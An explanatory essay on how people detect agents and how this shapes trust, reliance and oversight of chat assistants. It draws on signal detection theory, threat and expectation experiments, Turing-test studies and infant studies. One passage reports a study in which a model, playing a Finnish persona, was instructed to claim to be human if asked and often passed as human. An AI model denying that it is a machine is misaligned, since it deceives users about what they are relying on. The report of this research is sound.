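# How overactive agency detection shapes user trust and oversight of chat assistants

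## What are agency detection, reliance and oversight?

Agency detection is the judgement, from limited evidence, that an agent is present or has caused something. An agent is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person or an animal. People make this judgement constantly and sometimes get it wrong, as when a coat on a door briefly looks like an intruder. Since chat assistants such as ChatGPT came into wide use, some psychologists and philosophers have suggested that the same habit leads people to treat these programs as agents, and then to believe more of their output than they should. Whether, and to what extent, an AI system really is an agent is a separate, open question.

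Someone planning a trip to Jamaica might ask a chat assistant whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and be told in about a hundred fluent words that ordinary divers cannot get to the site and that it has protected status. This answer is wrong. It comes from an experiment that Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, which used right and wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to questions that few people can answer from memory. The user has to accept the answer, check it somewhere, or tell someone that it is wrong. The wording is little help, because language models produce invented content in the same fluent and often confident style as true content, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible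 AI*.

### Four steps between reading and acting

A user who reads that answer may respond in any of four ways. The user may have the impression that somebody has replied, which is perceiving an agent. The user may believe that this somebody knows about Jamaica or wants to help, which is attributing a mind. The user might rate the assistant's trustworthiness five out of seven in a survey. And the user may drop the dive from the itinerary, which is relying on the answer. People use "trusting AI" to mean any of the four, and when they argue about chat assistants they often use evidence about one to draw a conclusion about another.

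A person can perceive an agent without attributing much of a mind to it. Someone who watches a dozen moving dots and sees a human figure walking has detected an agent, but may have no opinion about what the walker is thinking. Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities. When researchers analyse people's ratings, they usually find two dimensions, intelligence (reasoning, planning) and experience (feeling, consciousness). Psychologists often call the intelligence dimension "agency", which is confusing here because someone can rate a program as a capable reasoner and still doubt that it has any goals. Anthropomorphism is the wider term for attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes functional agency, roughly the capacity to operate and get tasks done, from stronger kinds that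 involve intention or responsibility. A user who says the assistant "wants" to help could be attributing either functional agency or a stronger kind to it.

It is also unclear what should count as perceiving an agent. In the theoretical paper *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that fluent, responsive conversation makes users feel that an agent is present, even when they know and accept that the program has no inner life. If so, a survey question about whether ChatGPT is conscious measures users' considered beliefs and may miss this feeling entirely, which is a reason to be careful with null results from such questions.

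Users' stated trust in a chatbot can differ from how much they follow its advice. In July and August 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them advice under ChatGPT's name, and let them change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so that the researchers could control its accuracy. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT expressed more general trust in it, with a correlation of 0.25. They did not take more of its advice; the correlation was −0.10, and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against a positive one. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent did tend to take more of its advice.

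In that experiment, participants who said they trusted ChatGPT more on the countries task also tended to take more advice. The correlation was 0.58, so stated trust accounted for about a third of the variation in advice-taking between people. But participants answered the trust question at the end, so some may have judged their trust by remembering how often they had just followed the advice.

Chen and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence about cause, because it randomly assigned people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. In November 2024, with 470 participants, the companion video raised attributions of mental capacities to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 in the other groups. It did not raise stated trust, which was highest after the tool video (4.77) and reliably lower after the companion video (4.31).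 In August 2025, a new sample of 604 people answered eight factual questions while seeing GPT-4o's answers, which were attributed to a fictitious system called Theta. Those who had seen the companion video gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who had seen no video. The companion video therefore raised attributions of mental capacities with no clear increase in stated trust or agreement with Theta. But the rise in attributions was only about a third of a scale point, and any effect on behaviour that depended on it could easily be too small to detect.

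Human-factors researchers have long distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) starts from John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach a goal under uncertainty. Reliance is acting on the agent's output. Trust influences reliance, but so do other factors, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time and reducing workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may have a low opinion of a system and have to use it anyway. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students showed low trust in AI answers but high reliance on them, apparently because turning to an AI system was socially easier than turning to a human expert.

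### The claim as a chain

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) write that humans may have a hyperactive agency detection device (HADD), a hypothesised mechanism that evolved to detect agents too readily because missing one was dangerous. Conversation is a strong cue to agency, so people perceive a mind in chatbots. They worry that people who see a chatbot as more humanlike will then trust its accurate and inaccurate content alike.

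Chat framing means presenting a system as a conversational partner through turn-taking, first-person speech, a name or a persona. The testable claim is that this framing makes users perceive the system more strongly as an agent, and that this perception makes them rely more on wrong answers and check answers and report errors less often.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. Chat framing might add nothing if a fluent paragraph already gives the impression of an author, whether or not it begins with "I". Users might perceive an agent and trust it less for that reason, since agents can be careless or have something to sell. Or reliance and reporting might both increase, because a conversational partner is easier to contradict than a results page. The evidence Reinecke and colleagues cite for a link between anthropomorphism and over-trust is mostly about how much people say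 they trust voice assistants, self-driving cars and a simulated chatbot. Reinecke and colleagues reasonably expect that people will therefore accept more wrong answers, but the studies they cite do not show this directly.

Even if chat framing makes people accept more wrong answers, it might also make them accept more right ones. The net effect could be good or bad, and researchers need a way to count both kinds of answers to tell which.

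### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. It applies both to deciding whether an agent is present and to deciding whether to accept a chat assistant's answer.

| | Detecting an agent | Accepting an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | An agent is there and the person reports one | The answer is right and the user accepts it |
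| Miss | An agent is there and the person reports none | The answer is right and the user rejects it |
| False alarm | No agent is there and the person reports one | The answer is wrong and the user accepts it |
| Correct rejection | No agent is there and the person reports none | The answer is wrong and the user rejects it |

In the right-hand column, a false alarm is over-reliance and a miss is under-reliance. Both are behaviours, so a programmer who merges insecure code from a language model has over-relied on it, regardless of how much they say they trust such models.

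The theory assumes that every case gives the person some quantity of evidence for "yes", that this quantity varies from case to case along a bell curve, and that the curve for true cases sits higher than the curve for false ones. The person says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, or how well the person tells the two kinds of case apart. Response bias, written c, is where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between them. On the simplest assumption, that both curves are equally wide,

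d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell the cases apart at all. A negative c is a general leaning towards yes and a positive c a leaning towards no. (A hit rate of exactly 100% would make z infinite, so researchers usually apply a small correction to the counts.)

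Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) used these formulas to study agency detection in *I see moving people*, where 74 people judged whether clouds of moving dots contained a human walker. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used them in *Beyond AI advice* to study how people decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. They took the idea from Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), who proposed it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* for detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Anyone comparing such studies has to check what the researchers treat as the signal. If the signal is a wrong output and "yes" means flagging it, d′ is the same as when the signal is a correct output and "yes" means accepting it, but c has the opposite sign.

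In these terms, HADD is a claim about c, that people lean towards reporting agents. The complaint that users trust chat assistants too much is vaguer, because false alarms rise both when someone leans further towards yes and when someone gets worse at telling right answers from wrong. The table's two columns also differ in a way that no formula removes. Szymanek and colleagues knew which displays contained a walker because they had made them, and the question of whether it is possible to dive at Port Royal has an answer. But nobody can score a user as right or wrong for perceiving an agent in a chat assistant without first settling whether one is there.

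### A worked example

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The designers then put a warning about errors above the chat window. Over the next 100 answers, again 80 right and 20 wrong, the user accepts 60 of the right ones and 7 of the wrong ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 60 |
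| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 7 |
| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| d′ | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| c | −1.16 | −0.14 |
| Answers handled correctly (of 100) | 81 | 73 |

Over-reliance has fallen by more than half because the user's threshold, c, has moved, and the user now accepts fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. A study that counted only wrong answers would miss the drop in right answers and report a success. The user's sensitivity, d′, has hardly changed. Its rise of 0.09 is no evidence of improvement, because with only 20 wrong answers the standard error of each d′ is more than 0.3. If d′ had stayed at exactly 0.97 while c moved to its new value, the formulas would predict acceptance of 59 right answers and 7 wrong ones, almost exactly what happened. To get down to 7 wrong answers through greater sensitivity alone, with c unchanged, the user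 would have needed a d′ of about 3.1, and would then have kept accepting practically every right answer.

Whether the warning is a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The user avoids 8 wrong answers but loses 16 right ones, so the warning is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one. That is surely true for a drug dose but probably not for a pub quiz. In the quiz, the user's tendency to accept answers, which looked like gullibility, was close to the best policy for someone with their sensitivity, because four in five answers were right. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that lowering people's trust may also lead them to avoid a system altogether without making them better at judging when to rely on it.

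Well-judged reliance is called calibration, the match between how much a user relies on a system and how reliable the system is for the task. The example shows why the overall acceptance rate is a poor test of calibration. The user accepted 91 of 100 answers before the warning and 67 afterwards, from an assistant that was right 80 times, so the acceptance rate went from 11 points too high to 13 points too low. Someone who accepted 80 answers at random would match the assistant's reliability exactly, but would on average accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, with a d′ of zero. That person would handle an average of 68 answers correctly, fewer than the user in the example did before or after the warning. To be calibrated in a useful sense, a user has to rely more on the answers, or at least the kinds of question, where the assistant is more often right.

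In real data, the results depend heavily on which cases the researchers count. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets from studies published between 2019 and 2024, with more than 41,000 judgements. Most of the systems were purpose-built classifiers for tasks such as spotting skin cancer or deepfakes; one was ChatGPT 3.5. Counting only cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI, they found that people took up correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. For studies that didn't collect a first answer, they estimated these rates from a control group. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means that people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and leaned markedly towards rejecting it.

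Chen and colleagues instead counted how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's, including when they would have given that answer anyway. Agreement was 71% when Theta was right and 80% when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Taken at face value, the figures give a d′ slightly below zero and a c of about −0.7, a leaning towards yes. But a person who guesses on a question with two options will agree with any assistant half the time, which alone raises Chen and colleagues' figures. The comparison is therefore not enough to conclude that people resist classifiers and give in to chatbots.

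The scheme also has limits that more accurate counting would not fix. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion, and then it is neither signal nor noise. The user also has more than two options, because they can gather more evidence before deciding. Five minutes on a dive operator's website, for example, would raise anyone's sensitivity on Port Royal. Someone may routinely check even sources they think well of, so a low rate of checking is not the same as a high level of trust.

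### Users as overseers

Overseeing an AI system means checking, approving, correcting or stopping what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly, as deliberate human activity that combines monitoring with intervention to reduce risk. Under this definition, an organisation has to designate people for oversight, train them, and give them the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. In the paper's example, a hospital uses an AI tool to flag possible bleeding on head scans. Radiologists review the flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for gradual decline in the tool's performance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of this general kind for high-risk systems.

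Nobody has that job for the question about Port Royal. Only the user sees the answer, and they asked because they didn't know it. *Verification Without Distrust* treats users' everyday checking of answers as a form of oversight in its own right. It is a weak form by the standard of Gaube and colleagues, because the user may not understand enough to spot the error and has no power over anything beyond that one conversation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor performance across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. An error that a user notices reaches the developers only if the user reports it to the assistant, its maker or a colleague who can pass it on.

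Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined two large collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, one running from April 2023 to October 2025 and the other up to July 2025. They used a language model to classify users' replies to the assistants' answers. Among 368,644 replies to answers that contained something checkable, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. Only 1.33% of the answers included a written web address, so a user who wanted to check often had to leave the chat or ask the same assistant whether it was sure.

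Readers can easily infer too much from that 28.7%, in either direction. The logs do not record which answers were wrong, so we cannot compute a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, and a user who objects may be objecting to a correct answer. The logs also do not record searches in another browser tab or what anyone privately thought, and the count excludes users who read an answer and left without replying. Developers have much the same problem, because silence after a wrong answer looks like silence after a right one. Where they use people's ratings as a training signal, a thumbs-up for the Port Royal answer enters the data as a success.

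## When do people see agents that are not there, and miss ones that are?

The idea that people detect agents too readily began as a theory of religion. In 1980 the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that people come to believe in gods because they habitually mistake natural things and events for humanlike beings. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea to agents of every kind and named it the hyperactive agency detection device (HADD). Writers on chat assistants, including Reinecke and colleagues, have borrowed it. Psychologists have tested it with moving dots, noisy recordings and virtual forests, and the results are much less favourable than its popularity suggests.

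### Better safe than sorry

Guthrie starts from the fact that what we see and hear seldom settles what caused it. A rustle in the bushes could be the wind or a person, so the mind has to guess. Guthrie thinks a sensible guess depends on what there is to lose as well as on what is likely. A walker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses a few seconds, while the opposite mistake could be fatal. Guthrie sums this up as "Better safe than sorry", a line Andersen (2017) quotes in *Predictive coding in agency detection*.

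Evolutionary psychologists call the general principle error management theory. Where one kind of error has had much worse consequences than another over many generations, natural selection should favour minds that lean towards the less serious error, even if they then make more errors in total. On this view, a well-designed detector would produce frequent false alarms, so stories of people being fooled support the theory. The theory also seems to explain why people often mistake coats for intruders, while we hardly ever hear of the opposite mistake.

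In Barrett's account, HADD registers only that an agent is present, and people then use their ordinary ability to reason about minds to attribute beliefs and desires to it. Barrett and the anthropologist Scott Atran expect the detector to be most active when people are in danger or looking for prey, whereas Guthrie expects a fairly steady bias in all circumstances. All three expect more false alarms when the evidence is ambiguous.

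### When a hair trigger pays

Whether costly misses justify a low threshold also depends on how often agents are actually about. Let p be the probability that an agent is present before the walker hears anything. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing such a rustle if an agent is there, divided by the probability of hearing it if none is. An L of 1 means that the rustle is no evidence either way. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after the rustle:

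P(agent | rustle) / P(no agent | rustle) = [p / (1 − p)] × L

Suppose that correct judgements cost nothing. Reporting an agent then has an expected cost of P(no agent | rustle) × cost of a false alarm. Staying quiet has an expected cost of P(agent | rustle) × cost of a miss. The walker does better to report an agent whenever staying quiet would cost more, which is when

L > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

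If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm and agents are present on 5% of occasions, the threshold is 19 × 0.01 = 0.19, so the walker should jump even at a sound that is five times as probable without an agent as with one. If agents are present on only 0.1% of occasions and the harms are the same, the threshold is 999 × 0.01, or about 10, so the walker should ignore any sound that is less than about ten times as probable with an agent as without. With this ratio of harms, agents must be present on more than about 1% of occasions before the walker should jump at a sound that is more probable without an agent than with one.

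If we assume, as is usual, two equally wide bell curves, the best response bias c is the natural logarithm of the threshold for L, divided by d′. For a walker with a d′ of 2, who is fairly good at telling an animal from the wind, the two places compare as follows.

| | Agents present 5% of the time | Agents present 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for L | 0.19 | 10 |
| Best response bias, c | −0.83 | +1.15 |
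| Harmless sounds that set off an alarm | 43% | 1.6% |
| Real agents missed | 3% | 56% |
| Alarms that turn out to be false | 89% | 97% |

Nearly all alarms are false in both places, even where the walker is strongly biased towards "no" and misses more than half of the agents. Many false alarms over a lifetime are therefore poor evidence that a person's agency detector is hyperactive. The false alarms people remember are also a biased sample of their errors, because they usually find out when they have mistaken a coat on a door for a person, but seldom when they have failed to notice someone. To measure which way people lean, researchers have to count both false alarms and misses.

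The calculation favours the theory by assuming that correct judgements have no bad consequences. A walker who spots the bear may still get eaten, so detection prevents less than the full harm of a miss, and the threshold should be higher. The calculation also concerns what to do rather than what to perceive. Someone can hurry away from a rustle while thinking it was probably the wind, in which case the possible harm has changed their behaviour without producing a false perception.

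Andersen raises a different problem, that nobody has specified how HADD works internally. Without a model of its workings, it is hard to predict when HADD should misfire, or to explain how people so prone to false alarms could coordinate well enough to hunt large game.

### Snakes, horror music and a dark basement

If HADD evolved to protect people from predators, frightened people should see more agents. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested this in six experiments with 233 people, mostly students in Amsterdam. In four of the experiments, participants watched two-second clips of white dots and said whether they had seen a human figure. Half of the clips contained a walker made of 12 dots, hidden among 48, 96 or 192 others. In the other half, the researchers scrambled the walker's dots. To make participants feel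 threatened, the researchers used pictures of snakes, guns and knives, or a menacing orchestral piece by Penderecki. In another experiment, participants wore a virtual-reality headset that placed them in a dark basement and listened for spoken words in white noise.

None of this made people report more agents that were not there. In all five of these experiments, participants leaned towards saying that no agent was present. The basement was the most frightening setting, with an average anxiety rating of 2.8 out of 5 against 1.8 in a virtual desert, but people there reported, if anything, fewer voices. As the white noise got louder, participants leaned further towards answering "absent", even though ambiguity should trigger HADD.

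The theory is about harmful mistakes, but these tasks penalised neither kind of error. If the researchers had fined people for misses, anyone who wanted to keep their money would have leaned towards "present", with or without an evolved bias. Maij and colleagues credit this point to the psychologist Ryan McKay. An inbuilt bias should show most clearly when both errors carry the same penalty, and in these experiments people leaned away from "present".

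The weak part of the study is the threat. One set of pictures failed because participants found the guns and snakes no more alarming than the comparison pictures, which included a cockroach and a dirty toilet. The pictures and music also had nothing to do with the dots. *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* (Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen, 2024) addressed this second problem by making the agents themselves the danger. Participants spent five minutes in a foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they noticed one of the beings that supposedly lived there, though the forest was empty. The instructions told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, but led both groups to expect the same number.

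Among the 199 people in the final sample, those who expected hostile beings were more anxious and pressed the button 4.89 times on average, against 3.08 in the neutral group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060), and a further test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. More anxious people also reported more beings, with a correlation of 0.24, but hearing footsteps in the fog could just as easily have made them anxious. Szymanek and colleagues cite two other research groups that did find that threat increased agency detection. It is therefore still uncertain whether fear has an effect, but any effect is probably modest at the levels of fear a laboratory can produce.

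Because the forest is empty, the researchers can count false alarms but not misses, so they cannot tell response bias from poor sensitivity. Several participants also mistook their own avatar's footsteps for someone else's. Others had assumed that just hearing a being did not count as a detection, and later wished they had pressed the button more often.

### Faces in static and purposeful triangles

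People can see agents on very little evidence. Across six experiments by Maij and colleagues, participants reported a human or an intention on 26.1% of the trials that contained none. Other researchers they cite found that people who look for faces in images of pure random noise report one as often as 30–40% of the time. This is strong evidence that people can see faces in noise, but weaker evidence that they generally lean toward seeing them. The participants had been asked to look for faces, and images of pure noise cannot be used to measure how many real faces they would have missed.

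The best evidence for the theory comes from studies of movement. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometrical shapes, and viewers described the shapes as characters with motives. Brian Scholl and Tao Gao have studied a related illusion, in which randomly moving shapes seem to chase a moving disc if they keep pointing at it. Even infants are sensitive to movement that looks self-propelled or goal-directed.

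Maij and colleagues used clips of this kind in their remaining experiment, which analysed responses from 37 people. Participants called the movement intentional in 96.2% of the clips in which the shapes did things like chase each other, 10.3% of those in which the shapes merely bounced off each other and the walls, and 55.1% of those with random movement. This was the only one of the six experiments in which people leaned towards answering "yes", and the researchers describe that leaning as close to zero. The random clips may also not have been fully neutral, because the shapes in them never touched, and shapes that always miss each other can look as if they are avoiding each other.

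The low figure for bouncing shapes matters as much as the high one for random movement, because it means that motion alone was not enough to make people see an agent. Heider and Simmel's film calls for similar caution because, as Szymanek and colleagues point out in their threat study, its makers designed the movements to tell a story. The film is good evidence that people will treat a triangle as an agent when it moves like one, but not that they see agents by default.

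Maij and colleagues cite a bargaining game studied by Carey Morewedge, in which people were more likely to think the other player was a human and not a computer when the outcome was bad for them. This suggests that people find it easier to blame a bad offer on a person than on a machine. In keeping with this, Maij and colleagues found that participants who saw the world as dangerous were slightly more inclined to report agents, whether or not the experiment had tried to frighten them.

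### Expectation and poor evidence

Andersen's alternative, which requires no special device, draws on predictive processing, a general theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Clear evidence overrides a mistaken expectation. In fog or noise, an agent and no agent explain the input about equally well, so L is close to 1 and the evidence barely changes the odds. People then tend to perceive what they expected. A visitor who hears pipes at night is likely to take the noise for a ghost if the house is supposed to be haunted, but not if it is an ordinary house.

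In terms of the threshold formula, Guthrie and Barrett explain false detections by how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, and Andersen explains them by p. An experimenter can distinguish the two accounts by changing p with a sentence of instructions while keeping the harm from each error the same.

Andersen and colleagues did this in a virtual forest that later served as the model for the one in the threat study. They told one group that there was a 95% chance of meeting at least one being and another group that the chance was 5%. Everyone then walked through the forest in clear weather and in dense mist. The forest again contained no beings, but the 95% group reported far more of them than the 5% group. Mist also increased false detections, but much less.

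Szymanek, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection*, ran a version that also counts misses. They blindfolded participants and played them 120 five-second recordings of a forest at night, half of which contained a faint made-up word. Half of the recordings also had white noise over them. They told one group that 75% of the recordings contained a voice, and the other that 25% did. The true figure was 50% for both groups. The table gives average error rates for the 104 people in the analysis, and the c calculated from those averages.

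| | Voices missed | Voices falsely reported | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told 75%, no white noise | 6% | 13% | −0.2 |
| Told 25%, no white noise | 7% | 7% | 0.0 |
| Told 75%, white noise | 26% | 20% | +0.1 |
| Told 25%, white noise | 39% | 8% | +0.6 |

A single misleading sentence had a large effect. In white noise, people who expected many voices imagined more than twice as many as people who expected few, and missed a third fewer real ones. The effect was smaller without the noise, as Andersen's account predicts. The formula for the best c explains why. For someone who believes the 75% figure and treats both errors as equally bad, the threshold for L is one third, so the best c is about −1.1 divided by d′. The worse people hear, the lower their d′ and the more a given expectation should shift their c.

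These listeners moved only about a third as far as they should have under the formula. They may have only half believed the researchers, or people may give their expectations less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

The results fit HADD poorly, because the only clear leaning towards "yes" came from people who had been led to expect voices and could hear well. Adding noise moved both groups towards "no". The results also fit Andersen's account poorly. On that account, people who expect many voices should lean further towards "yes" when they can't hear properly, but these people moved slightly towards "no", though the shift was not statistically reliable. A simpler explanation for this part of the data is that people say "yes" when they notice a voice and "no" when they don't, and noise makes voices harder to notice.

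Szymanek and colleagues found much the same with moving dots in 2026. Their participants heard the same two misleading figures, and the true figure was again 50%. The gap in response bias between the two groups was 1.55 standard deviations with 192 masking dots and 0.79 with 24. More masking dots again pushed both groups towards "no", so they missed more real walkers when the display was harder to read. In an exploratory analysis, the 26 people who guessed the purpose of the experiment before the halfway point showed no effect of expectation, so people may be able to set an expectation aside once they suspect that somebody has planted it.

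A defender of HADD could reply that people may have a high p in every situation because they grow up surrounded by other people, or that evolution might have built one in. Szymanek and colleagues allow for both possibilities in their threat study, and an inborn expectation of agents would be very hard to distinguish from an inborn fear of missing them. But any such expectation would have to be one that a sentence from an experimenter can largely override. The experiments give little support to the version of the theory that usually appears in discussions of technology, in which ambiguity alone makes people see an agent.

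### Believers and sceptics

HADD was proposed to explain religion, so believers in gods, ghosts or the paranormal should make more false detections than sceptics. Some early studies found this. In one that Andersen reviews, believers saw more faces in objects and scenery that contained none. In another, they more often reported seeing a walking person in moving dots that showed none, but only when the masking was light or moderate.

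Later results have mostly gone against the idea. Van Elk (2015), in *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, asked 55 visitors at two paranormal fairs in the Netherlands to sort blurry pictures into faces and houses. They classified 79% of the houses correctly but only 70% of the faces, so they mistook faces for houses more often than the reverse. This bias against faces was stronger among the sceptics. Maij and colleagues pooled 130 participants from four experiments and found no link between supernatural belief and response bias. There was also no dependable link in the threat study, the voice study or the 2026 study of moving dots.

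The participants in Amsterdam and in the virtual forest were not very religious, so a weak link between belief and false detection could easily have gone unnoticed. Belief and false detection could also be linked without HADD. On Andersen's account, religious teaching tells people where to expect spirits, and that expectation produces the sightings. Religions don't teach people to expect a walking figure made of 12 white dots, so there is no reason believers should see more of them in a laboratory.

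### Machines taken for people, and people taken for machines

Deciding whether a conversation partner is a person or a machine is also a detection task with a right answer. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. In the classic form, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran this test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected the model to fail, because models have less Finnish than English to learn from and because spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. After at least three rounds of questions, 17 of the 36 judges (47%) correctly identified the human, 16 (44%) chose the model, and 3 (8%) were undecided. With so few judges, the margin of error is wide enough that they may have been guessing or may have had a modest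 ability to tell the two apart, but they were certainly not good at it.

Many of them mistook colloquial language for a sign of the human. Judges said they had relied on it in 23 rounds, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The casual Finnish usually came from the model. In one round, the judge asked what advice the respondents would give to their ten-year-old selves. The judge picked the model's reply, which had a missing comma and a slangy verb form, over a human reply that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. Judges did somewhat better when they went by signs of a personal life or by what they knew of the technical limits of language models. They went wrong partly because they had an outdated idea of how machines write, so expectations again affected their judgments.

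The researchers had asked the model to write its own instructions for the part. It described a young Finn, used to typing quickly on a phone, who should avoid lists and constant friendly validation and claim to be human if asked. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. In English-language tests of GPT-4.5 and other models, which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025, judges picked the best-prompted models as the human more often than they picked the actual humans. Models passed those tests only when the researchers gave them a detailed persona. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones concludes that people "should be much less confident" that a stranger online is human.

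The classic test cannot show that people over-attribute humanity to machines, though these results are sometimes cited as proof that they do. A judge who picks the wrong respondent mistakes a machine for a person and a person for a machine, so the two errors are equally common by design. The test measures how well people can tell the two apart, and in the Finnish experiment they hardly could. Finding out which way people lean requires a test in which the judge assesses one conversation at a time and is free to give either answer.

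*Human or Machine?* (February 2026), a study of speech-to-speech AI systems, found that human judges correctly identified about 70% of spoken dialogues between two people and 84% of those between a person and a machine. They therefore mistook people for machines about 30% of the time and machines for people about 16% of the time. If "human" counts as "yes", this gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about +0.2, which is a slight bias towards "machine". Nine AI models given the same task were right only 45% of the time on average. Several of them, including GPT-4o-Audio-Preview, had a pronounced bias towards "human" and gave that answer for most of the dialogues.

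One study of speech is limited evidence, and other systems would produce different error rates. Participants in such a study also know that some of the voices are artificial, which gives them a reason to lean towards answering "machine". Someone who answers the phone at home may not consider that possibility, and could well mistake a machine for a person more often.

### When the user already knows

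A person who opens ChatGPT to ask about diving at Port Royal is not in the position of these judges. A judge does not know whether there is a human at the other end and has to work it out. The user knows that there is none. In the formula, p is close to zero, and the threshold for concluding that a human is typing is so high that no amount of fluent prose should reach it. Users who thank the assistant, or feel that somebody has answered them, have not made the judges' mistake, because they do not believe that the program is a human being. (The judges' question does arise in ordinary life, for instance in a customer-service chat that does not make clear who is replying.)

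The user may still wonder what sort of thing has replied, and whether it has goals or understands the question. The argument that missing an agent is worse than seeing one that is not there does not transfer easily to that question, because it depends on how much harm each error does. The harm in overlooking a bear is plain, but it is much less clear what a user would lose by failing to recognise an agent in a chat assistant, if there is one.

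In most of the experiments with dots, voices and forests, participants thought that somebody might be there, so their situation resembles the judges' more than the user's. Heider and Simmel's film is a closer parallel to the user's situation. Its viewers described a triangle's motives even though they did not suppose that it could want anything. Andersen notes that people attribute agency to simple shapes in such displays even when they know, on reflection, that there is none. If conversation works the same way, as Macrine argues, reminding users that they are talking to a program will tell them what they already know and may not weaken their impression of an agent.

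## What makes a chat assistant seem like an agent?

If reminding users that they are talking to a program does not remove the impression of an agent, something in the conversation must be producing it. Possible causes include replies that depend on what the user said, turn-taking, fluent language, the word "I", a name or persona, the timing of replies and expressions of feeling. Researchers have tested only some of these separately, and some of the clearest results come from studies of babies.

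### Objects that answer

In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) sat 12-month-olds in front of a brown furry object about the size of a dog, with no recognisable shape. For some babies, it beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as often, but regardless of what they did. Some versions had eyes, a nose and ears, and others had no face. After a minute, the object turned to one side, and the researchers recorded whether the baby looked the same way, as babies do when an adult turns to look at something.

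Each baby's score was the number of looks in the direction the object or adult turned, minus the number in the opposite direction. Babies who had met a faceless object that responded to them scored 1.35 on average, not far below the 1.62 of babies who had met an adult stranger. Babies also followed an object that had a face but did not respond (1.18). An object with both features worked about as well (1.54) as an object with only one. Babies did not follow the turns of an object that had no face and did not respond.

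The fact that the babies looked where the object turned does not prove that they attributed a mind to it. They may have learned only that it is useful to look where responsive things turn, and Johnson and colleagues accept that their results do not settle the question.

Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, asked whether people who only watch such an exchange also see the object as an agent. Adults watched a green, box-like object on a stage, which later turned towards one lamp and then another. The adults then wrote down what had happened and why the object had turned. The table shows how many used words such as "looking" or "wanting".

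| What the adults had seen first | Adults who described the box in mental terms |
|---|---|
| A person talked to the box and it beeped in reply | 11 of 19 |
| A person talked to the box and it stayed silent | 6 of 20 |
| The box beeped while a person sat silent | 3 of 16 |
| A person clapped sticks and the box beeped in reply | 2 of 17 |
| A set of lights flashed and the box beeped in reply | 2 of 17 |

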